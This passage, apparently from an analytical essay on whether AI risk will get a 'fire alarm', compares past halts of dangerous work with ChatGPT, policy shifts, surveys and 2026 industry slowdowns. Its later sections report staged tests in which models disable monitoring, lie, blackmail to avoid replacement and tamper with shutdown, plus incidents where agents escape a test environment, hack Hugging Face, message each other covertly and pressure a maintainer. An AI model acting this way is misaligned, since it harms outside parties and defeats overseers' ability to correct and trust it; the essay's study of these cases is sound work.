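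Taiwan acted much faster. It began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, using an organisation and plans it had created after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Its officials did not have to work out in public how frightened to be, because others had settled much of that years before. Grace makes the same point about the people who write fire rules, but the example also supports the critics, who argued that a society has to fund such signals in advance.

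### Who had to agree, and at what price

| What stopped | Time taken | Who had to agree | Cost of stopping | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC production | 13 years to a treaty, 22 to near-total phase-out in industrial countries | Governments of the main producers and users | Moderate, as substitutes were within reach | An ozone hole, but no identifiable victims |
| Some DNA experiments | 3 years | A small scientific field | Months of delay | None |
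| Germany's reactors | Under 4 months to a decision, 12 years to the last closure | One national parliament | Replacing the electricity | A disaster abroad |
| Much of daily life under Covid-19 | Weeks to months | Each government separately | Very high, but temporary | Mass illness and death |

Visible harm was neither necessary nor sufficient for a halt. The biologists stopped without it, and France kept its reactors running after Fukushima. The number of parties that had to agree seems to have mattered more. Germany could close its reactors whatever France did, and a lockdown protected a country's own people even if its neighbours did not impose one. Only the CFC case required rival producers in many countries to give up a profitable product together. That case took the longest to reach a binding decision, which was a treaty with built-in assurances rather than a spontaneous halt.

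How much people had to give up also mattered. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and the biologists expected to resume their experiments. Climate change, which Grace also lists, shows that people can gradually become thoroughly alarmed and still not stop what they are doing. Concern has grown for decades, countries have signed several international agreements, and there have been many visible disasters. But fossil fuels are far harder to replace than the gas in spray cans, and global emissions were still near record levels in the mid-2020s.

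Four famous cases are too few to separate these influences, especially as the halts that required little sacrifice also tended to involve few parties. But they do show that people sometimes halt dangerous work without an alarm. A halt to frontier AI training, like the CFC case, would involve relatively few producers. However, AI producers have no substitute to sell, and a country that stopped alone would still face the danger from countries that continued.

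### Whether the danger leaves enough time

Grace writes that the gradual spread of concern "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI, and that social pressure probably makes it slower than it should be. She and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whether the evidence will keep improving. If it does, each new result will give a few more people grounds to speak, and they will make it easier for others to do so. If the signs stay as arguable as Yudkowsky expects until AGI exists, people may have little new to discuss until it is too late.

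Even steadily improving evidence helps only if the danger develops more slowly than the discussion about it. The world responded late to ozone depletion, and scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone to recover until the 2060s, but the world survived the delay and had time to strengthen a treaty that was at first too weak. Covid-19 left far less room for delay, and an AI that escaped human control might leave none.

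Some people in the Manchester Woolworths fire, like many in Canter's survey of minor fires, first noticed something odd and took it for something harmless. People in a minor fire usually have time to correct this mistake, and nearly half of those in the survey went on to fight the fire themselves. Those in the Woolworths store had about two minutes. Yudkowsky's case for acting early is strongest if AI, like the Woolworths fire, leaves little time to correct such a mistake, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

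Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Yudkowsky credits with making worry about AI more respectable, came out in 2014. Counting from that year, people will have worried about AI for 13 years by 2027, as long as they had worried about CFCs before governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

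## ChatGPT and staged demonstrations as possible alarms

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers written questions in fluent prose, on a free public website. A million people signed up within five days. Some of Yudkowsky's readers later concluded that he had been wrong and that ChatGPT was the fire alarm.

Whether they are right depends on whether the release revealed that AI was dangerous as well as capable. The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* reserves "fire alarm" for events that reveal high capability, and "warning shot" for those in which an AI misbehaves or does damage. News that an AI is capable can lead people to do very different things, such as regulate it, invest in it or build a better one.

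### One product that everybody could try

Most people learned about Deep Blue and AlphaGo from the news, but anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT themselves. People posted their exchanges with it, so a user could see that it had surprised thousands of others in the same week. ChatGPT's release came closer to creating common knowledge than almost any earlier event in AI.

ChatGPT was also arguably one of the signs sceptics had asked for, an AI that seems smart in conversation. In 2022 it could converse well but made simple arithmetic errors and invented references, so Yudkowsky was probably wrong to expect this sign only when AGI was close.

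Some experts did react as if to an alarm. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, has said that ChatGPT made him rethink how soon human-level AI might arrive, and he turned his research towards safety. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks.

It also became easier to sound alarmed. In April 2022, before ChatGPT, *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) withdrew its appeal as "rash and ill-conceived" and included an apology. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that insulted and threatened some of its users. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* was its author's offer to panic while others were calm, in the hope of making panic respectable. By the end of March, according to *Widening Overton Window*, *Time* had published an article by Yudkowsky and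 several members of Congress had spoken about the risks of AI. A Fox News reporter had also raised the risk of extinction at a White House briefing, where the press secretary laughed before answering him.

People usually agree on whether a fire alarm has rung, but even those already worried about AI disagreed about which event was the alarm. One reader of the Bing Chat post replied that the alarm had been ringing for years and that many people had only now heard it. Another found Bing Chat frightening, but in ways he had expected from earlier models, and thought nobody could use it to explain clearly why AI might end humanity.

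### What governments did, and undid

On 4 May 2023 the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met Vice-President Kamala Harris at the White House, and in July seven companies promised the administration that they would test their models for safety. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest new models to report their safety tests to the government.

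Two days later, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not, and listed problems of control among the risks. This is the best evidence that the danger itself had become public knowledge among governments, since rivals signed the same statement. A commenter on the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* pointed out that the text does not mention an AI takeover or human extinction. The signatories promised to cooperate on research and policy but did not commit to stopping any AI development.

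Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute. *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the institute's three functions as testing advanced systems, doing safety research and sharing information. The institute could tell ministers that a model was dangerous, but it had no power to keep the model off the market.

The European Union was already writing an AI law when ChatGPT came out. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Governments had begun discussing such rules before ChatGPT, but its success made them a central issue. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the proposed rules, partly to protect their own AI companies. The final act, in force since August 2024, still requires extra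 testing and reporting for the most powerful general-purpose models. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk uses.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. Three days later he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), whose stated purpose was to maintain American leadership in AI. The Republican platform of 2024 had promised the repeal, which suggests that politicians risked little by treating the danger lightly. In February 2025 France hosted a successor to the Bletchley summit and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement.

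### What changed in people's minds

Several studies compare the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of the release. It used software to find sentences with language about danger, such as "warn", "risk" and "harm". *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) asked representative samples of about 1,200 Americans the same questions in late 2021 and in the spring of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 and compared their answers with those from a similar 2022 survey.

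| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Share of those articles with language about danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Americans who agree that AI may harm them personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
| Americans who agree that it may harm future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| Year by which researchers give human-level AI an even chance | 2060 | 2047 |
| Researchers' median probability that AI causes human extinction or something similar | 5% | 5% |

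Articles that mentioned danger from AI became much more common after ChatGPT's release, mainly because there were far more articles about AI. Multiplying the number of articles by the share that mentioned danger gives about 50 such articles a month before the release and about 377 after it. If the share had stayed the same, the later figure would still have been about 317. The increase may be somewhat exaggerated, because Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

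The tone changed too. Two people independently read 400 of the sentences about danger. They judged that AI was presented as the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a study of headlines in major newspapers that also found more coverage and more negative sentiment. Much of the new worry in Ryazanov and colleagues' sample concerned fraud, abuse and cheating in exams, although vague references to the dangers of AI roughly doubled. Yudkowsky had predicted that any general panic would be unrelated to real progress and would concern relatively trivial dangers. Real progress did cause this wave of worry, but he was partly right about which dangers it would concern.

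Public concern rose, but not at once. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38 per cent in December 2022. The December figure, from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, was almost the same as in 2021, so the increase came during the following months of news, rival products and open letters. Concern rose at least as much among people who had heard only a little about AI as among those who had heard a lot, so close familiarity with the technology probably did not cause the worry.

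ChatGPT was not the only possible cause of these changes. Anthis and colleagues trace the surge in debate to mid-2022, when a Google engineer said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Enthusiasm and worry can also grow together. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77 per cent were enthusiastic about the benefits of chatbots and 70 per cent were worried about their risks, so many people must have felt both.

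The researchers' answers show most clearly that expectations about AI's capability can change without a matching change in expectations about its danger. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which they gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving moved only one year earlier. It then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. Yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction did not change, and on a related question, the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. They also disagreed about the best pace for AI progress. About 35 per cent would have felt most optimistic if it slowed down and 38 per cent if it sped up, while the rest preferred the current speed.

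Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rival models had all appeared by then, and the survey does not show how much each contributed. But if the events of that year were an alarm for researchers, the alarm was about how soon AI would arrive. A 50 per cent chance by 2047 is still far from a consensus that AGI is near.

Three years after ChatGPT's release, Gary Marcus (2025) argued in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that models of this type would not lead to AGI. AI has advanced a great deal since he wrote, but his essay shows that a sign everyone could examine was still open to dispute.

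Others accepted the progress but doubted the danger. In *AI safety*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the AI which had astonished the world still seemed very different from the relentless kind that might intend to doom humanity. It wasn't obvious to him how far progress in the first kind should make people more afraid of the second. Someone with this view can be impressed by ChatGPT and still see no reason to halt AI development.

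### The race that followed

ChatGPT alarmed Google because it threatened the company's search business. Ryazanov and colleagues quote a report that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, issued a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft unveiled Bing Chat the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

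Anthropic had a working version of its model Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT made that restraint pointless, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

Private investment in generative AI then rose to about $25 billion in 2023, roughly eight times the 2022 figure, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent around $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023 and around $400 billion in 2025, with AI data centres accounting for most of the increase. The governments at Bletchley cited accelerating investment as one reason that understanding the risks was urgent.

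Some of this would have happened anyway. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, Google had comparable models, and somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or two. But the speed of the rivals' response is good evidence that ChatGPT brought the race forward. The evidence that it also reduced the danger is weaker, because the change in attitudes soon levelled off and governments partly reversed their policies.

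In the two-lab game, ChatGPT's success raised what a lab could expect to gain by continuing while its rival paused, which can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Each company could also tell that its competitors had seen how much there was to gain. This common knowledge helped the companies coordinate only by letting each confidently expect the others to race.

### Staged tests of deception, blackmail and shutdown

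ChatGPT showed a huge audience what AI could do, but it revealed little about whether AI might turn against people. Researchers have since tried to demonstrate that risk directly by placing models in invented situations where misbehaving would help them reach a goal or avoid being replaced.

An early and widely reported case came in December 2024, when Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, described experiments on six models from several companies. The researchers gave a model a goal, often told it to pursue that goal at all costs, and left files for it to find. In one test, the files revealed that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down if it acted on the goal. OpenAI's o1 tried to switch off the monitoring in 5 per cent of runs. When the researchers questioned o1 after it had schemed in a test, it kept up the deception in more than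 85 per cent of its answers.

Some news reports described an AI that had tried to escape and lied about it. Critics answered that the researchers had given a model a role, told it that nothing else mattered, and left a single obvious way to succeed. Apollo's staff replied that some models schemed occasionally even without the instruction to put the goal above everything else, but they judged that o1 was not capable enough for such behaviour to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI published Apollo's findings on the day it released the full version of o1 to customers.

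In Anthropic's best-known test, from May 2025, researchers made Claude Opus 4 an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In 84 per cent of runs it threatened to expose the affair, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. The researchers had deliberately left it little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced, and they reported that it preferred milder methods, such as pleading with managers, when it had them. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", did not mention that the company and the engineer were invented.

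In June Anthropic reported a similar experiment on 16 models from several developers, and most of the models resorted to blackmail at least some of the time. The researchers published their code so that others could repeat the work, and said they knew of no case of a model doing this in real use.

In the third example, Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked models to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. In results published in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, although it had instructions to allow the shutdown.

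Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They added a sentence saying that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the tampering stopped. Palisade then tested clearer instructions on more models. In September 2025 it reported that several, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, still sometimes interfered when told not to. In one case this happened in 97 per cent of runs. The objection led to a better experiment, but that took months, and few people who saw the first headlines would have followed the exchange.

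### Why a controlled test stays arguable

In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, compared this research with attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Enthusiastic trainers had reported conversations with the apes, but recordings later suggested that the apes were largely imitating them. Summerfield's team thought that studies of AI scheming too often relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper comparisons, and attributed models' behaviour to wants and intentions without testing simpler explanations, though the team did not claim that the danger was imaginary.

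Their criticism matters most when a harmless model would behave in the same way as a dangerous one. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would blackmail someone in ordinary use. In a contrived scenario, a dangerous model might resort to blackmail with probability 0.9, and a harmless model that merely continues the story might do so with probability 0.8. Seeing blackmail would then raise the sceptic's estimate only from 20 to 22 per cent. In a plainer scenario, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.02, and a single case of blackmail would raise the estimate to 79 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a high rate of blackmail in a contrived scenario can be weaker evidence of danger than a low rate in a plainer one.

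The usual reply is that the reason for the behaviour doesn't matter, because a model that blackmails an engineer while playing a villain does the same harm as one that wants to survive. This is a good reply if similar cues will turn up in real work, and a company's emails do sometimes contain both secrets and plans to replace software. It gives companies a reason to be careful about what they let models control, but it doesn't show that models have lasting goals of their own, which is what people who call for a halt fear most.

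Models can also notice that they are being tested. In Anthropic's June 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model blackmailed only to give the researchers the story they wanted. But it also means that a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had cut covert misbehaviour in o3 from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. They warned that part of the improvement came from the model's greater awareness of being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 stated that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use. Reassuring results have therefore become open to dispute,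 as well as alarming ones.

Observers can also dispute the motives of the people who publish the tests. Some sceptics see an alarming result as advertising for a powerful product when it comes from a developer, and as advocacy when it comes from a campaigning non-profit. Developers have weakened the warning by publishing such results alongside new models. Anthropic described the blackmail on the day it released Claude Opus 4, so a customer could reasonably infer that the company did not think the result was a reason to stop.

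Researchers could make a demonstration harder to dismiss by giving the model an ordinary task, no instruction to succeed at any cost, and an easy honest alternative. They could predict the result in advance and change one detail at a time, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did. Sceptics and rival companies could run the test themselves. Researchers can also try to remove the model's awareness that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic's staff suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved more in some tests.

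The most persuasive evidence would come from real use, where nobody had written the scenario, as in some of the incidents of 2026. But by then the harm may already have happened, and researchers stage these tests to learn of it sooner. The tests seem to have had little effect on general opinion so far. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in August 2023, before any of these three demonstrations. The question was about AI in daily life, so it could have missed a growing fear of losing control. But if the public had heard a fire alarm between the two surveys, the answers would probably have changed.

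## The AI incidents of 2026 and the calls to slow down

In 2024 and 2025, models lied and blackmailed in test scenarios that researchers had written. In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, attacked real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Less than two months after the first of these attacks became public, the heads of four leading AI developers publicly agreed that progress should slow down. These events are the closest test so far of Yudkowsky's argument, and people worried about AI had disagreed for years about how such a test would turn out.

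### Whether a warning shot would change policy

Nate Soares took the pessimistic side in an October 2022 post, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. Early in 2021 he had advised people working on global risks to treat Covid-19 as a rehearsal for AI. The pandemic had killed millions, and research that makes viruses more dangerous looked fairly easy to ban because few scientists did it, governments paid for much of it, and no large industry depended on it. Governments did not ban it, and Soares inferred that they would do no better with AI, where far more money was at stake.

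His example has weakened a little since. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding the most dangerous research of this kind in countries such as China, and to suspend it in the United States until a stricter policy was ready. But the response was partial and came five years after the pandemic began.

People who expect more from warning shots can point to the history of safety law, much of which legislators wrote after disasters. In November 1961 the German maker of thalidomide, a sedative, withdrew it because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Less than eleven months later the United States had a law requiring drug companies to prove that their products worked. American regulators had never approved thalidomide, and the objection to it was about safety, not effectiveness. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely because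 of its prices, and the scandal got his bill through Congress.

Drug companies were rich and had opposed Kefauver, so money alone does not explain why Covid-19 led to so little reform. The certainty about the cause and the existence of a bill seem to matter more. Nobody could dispute what had harmed the thalidomide children, and Kefauver had a bill ready, whereas experts still disagree about whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic. On this view, the response to an AI incident would depend on how clearly AI was to blame, how visible the victims were, and whether a politician had already drafted a bill.

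### The attack on Hugging Face

AI was clearly to blame for the main incident of 2026, but its victims were hard to see. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, agents that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped a closed test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for answers to the test. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI had meant many of these agents to work separately, but they had found a way to leave each other messages and divided up the work. None of this raised their scores, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI was grading them.

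Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced on 21 July that OpenAI's models were responsible. In its full account of 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal system. The managers who handled the crash did not understand the significance of the message board, so staff repaired the system and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new board. OpenAI blames weak procedures for passing on early warnings. Its account does not suggest that anyone kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of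 accelerating ambition*, mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the attacks. If that is right, some employees did speak up and their superiors overruled them, and making it less embarrassing to raise concerns would not have prevented that.

OpenAI has since given its staff a procedure for responding to the most severe alerts from its monitoring. The people on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they no longer have to agree on how worried to be before they act.

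The attack was harder to explain away than the staged blackmail. Hugging Face is a real company, and some of the agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking it was arguably unauthorised. A sceptic could still answer that OpenAI had told the agents to hack something. It had also set them some tasks that may have been impossible, since none of its models had solved 198 of the 898, and had run them without the safeguards its customers' models have. When OpenAI later ran a similar test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Some agents also refused to join the attack. So the incident is strong evidence that capable agents can get out of control when their developer is careless, but weaker evidence that ordinary products will behave this way.

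About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and gained access to real systems. Britain's AI Security Institute also had an incident in July, which it described in an October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

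When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. This counts against the explanation that it had thought the target was part of an exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so nobody can be sure that they were safer.

Even Hugging Face, the victim of the first attack, and OpenAI, the company responsible, did not agree on its lesson, though both saw it as a reason for more people to use capable AI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its help. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he said the attack proved that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and he called for every defender to have broad access to AI. OpenAI argued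 that models good at hacking could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Campaigners for a halt had feared this kind of response to a warning shot.

OpenAI also slowed down, pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. By 26 August some of its research was slowly resuming, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to a July letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow development if necessary. A popular commentator who posts as Roon called the pauses a possible success for the letter and suggested pausing "proactively" next time.

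### From a resignation to a common position

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He wrote that some people who work on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The Associated Press reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

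*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Yudkowsky had expected researchers to be afraid of sounding frightened until the very end. Hubinger's reply may be better evidence about this fear of embarrassment than Coxon's resignation, because Coxon had already decided to leave the industry when he posted, while Hubinger had a senior job to lose. Hubinger still held that job a week later.

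At 10 a.m. in New York on Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) gives the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown by the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

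Amodei had rejected a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He conceded that the attack was easy to dismiss because it had injured nobody and cost little, but he thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, might be able to take over the whole internet.

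Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democracies would agree, with help from governments, on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

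These nine hours probably brought the leading labs closer to common knowledge than anything before them. The four men made their statements in public, three of them were answering the first, and each could be confident that the other three had read his. But the statements created common knowledge only of what each man said he wanted. A lab gives up little by endorsing something, so rivals learned little about what each lab would do. Altman's endorsement came with a decision that gave up somewhat more. In an interview the day before, he had said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

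### What people could still dispute

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, saw the weakness of the endorsements at once. That Saturday night, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was either "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a ploy for the coming elections. Regulatory capture here means established companies obtaining rules that hold back their competitors. Sacks repeated the charge when Amodei proposed a law in November.

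A company can believe in a danger and also profit from regulating it, so the charge does not show that the warnings were false. Sacks's test was still fair, because a company that wanted only favourable rules would be unlikely to make a large sacrifice before it got them. The Associated Press notes that other sceptics regard talk of extinction as advertising meant to make AI products seem all-powerful, and Coxon had felt the need to deny that his posts were a "marketing stunt". His forecast was also hard for outsiders to check because it relied partly on what people inside the companies believed.

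That weekend Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Experts were also divided over a report in which Anthropic described attempts to use its Claude models for research that could help in making biological weapons. People in Canter's fires looked to senior staff to judge how serious the danger was. If people look to their leaders in the same way about AI, a president's reassurance could outweigh many researchers' worry.

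The public may have had a false alarm in November. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the failures had drawn attention to AI, although the government and the companies said there was no evidence that they were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure. AI was indirectly involved, because organisations were hurrying to repair software flaws that it had found, and hurried repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for the National Security Agency's failure.

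The suspicion shows how much the summer had changed people's expectations, since few would have thought of AI first if the same systems had failed in 2022. If people blame AI for ordinary failures and then hear that they were wrong, they may be slower to believe a correct report, as happens with a fire alarm that goes off too often.

### Between alarm and action

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, describes the labs as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Strictly, companies that would slow down given that assurance are in an assurance game, so credible promises and inspectors might be enough to get them to do so.

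Amodei's first step would help with this, because evaluators working inside a rival company can report whether it is keeping its commitments. But American companies cannot give one another assurances about China. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, above all China, or projects in those countries would pull ahead. Berkowitz found no similar change of heart in China.

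The companies also had a lot of money at stake. AI shares fell in the week after the four endorsements, and forecasters expected spending on AI equipment and buildings to reach as much as 2.5 per cent of American output in 2027, so a real slowdown could have hurt the whole economy. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial share offering on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). In its leaked prospectus, the company had warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Investors could read both statements and still bought the shares. They may have thought the warning was a legal formality, or believed it and reasoned that refusing to buy would not make anyone safer.

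Competition law was another obstacle. On 18 September, six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

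Whatever its merits, the suit put the companies in an awkward position. The clearest way for them to reassure one another is to state a plan and agree to it publicly, but the subscribers cited such public agreement as evidence of a conspiracy. A government order would remove this difficulty, because companies that all obey a law have not conspired.

No such order came. On 29 September Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House to sign a one-page safety accord he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Basu writes that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, mentions future laws only vaguely, and otherwise leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", and Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

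The government had shown in June that it could act quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns. The department did not need public agreement about the danger, let alone common knowledge of it. But the order restricted who could use the models, and officials might not have the same legal power over training.

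### What had stopped by December

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. He said that the delay was not a response to any incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects.

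Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. He put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. The delay was therefore a real sacrifice, and Anthropic accepted it without a matching promise from anyone. Sacks had asked for voluntary restraint of roughly this kind. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors evidently did not expect a short delay to do much harm, and they might react very differently to a halt.

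*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, also outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would limit how quickly companies could use AI to build better AI, and let the government block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Amodei suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic would begin with an experimental 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The gap between the two periods roughly indicates how much longer a company is willing to wait if its rivals must wait too.

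| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its latest models by reinforcement learning | Paused in the summer; some research was slowly resuming by late August |
| OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind | On hold when OpenAI last reported on it, in August |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Delayed from November to January at the earliest |
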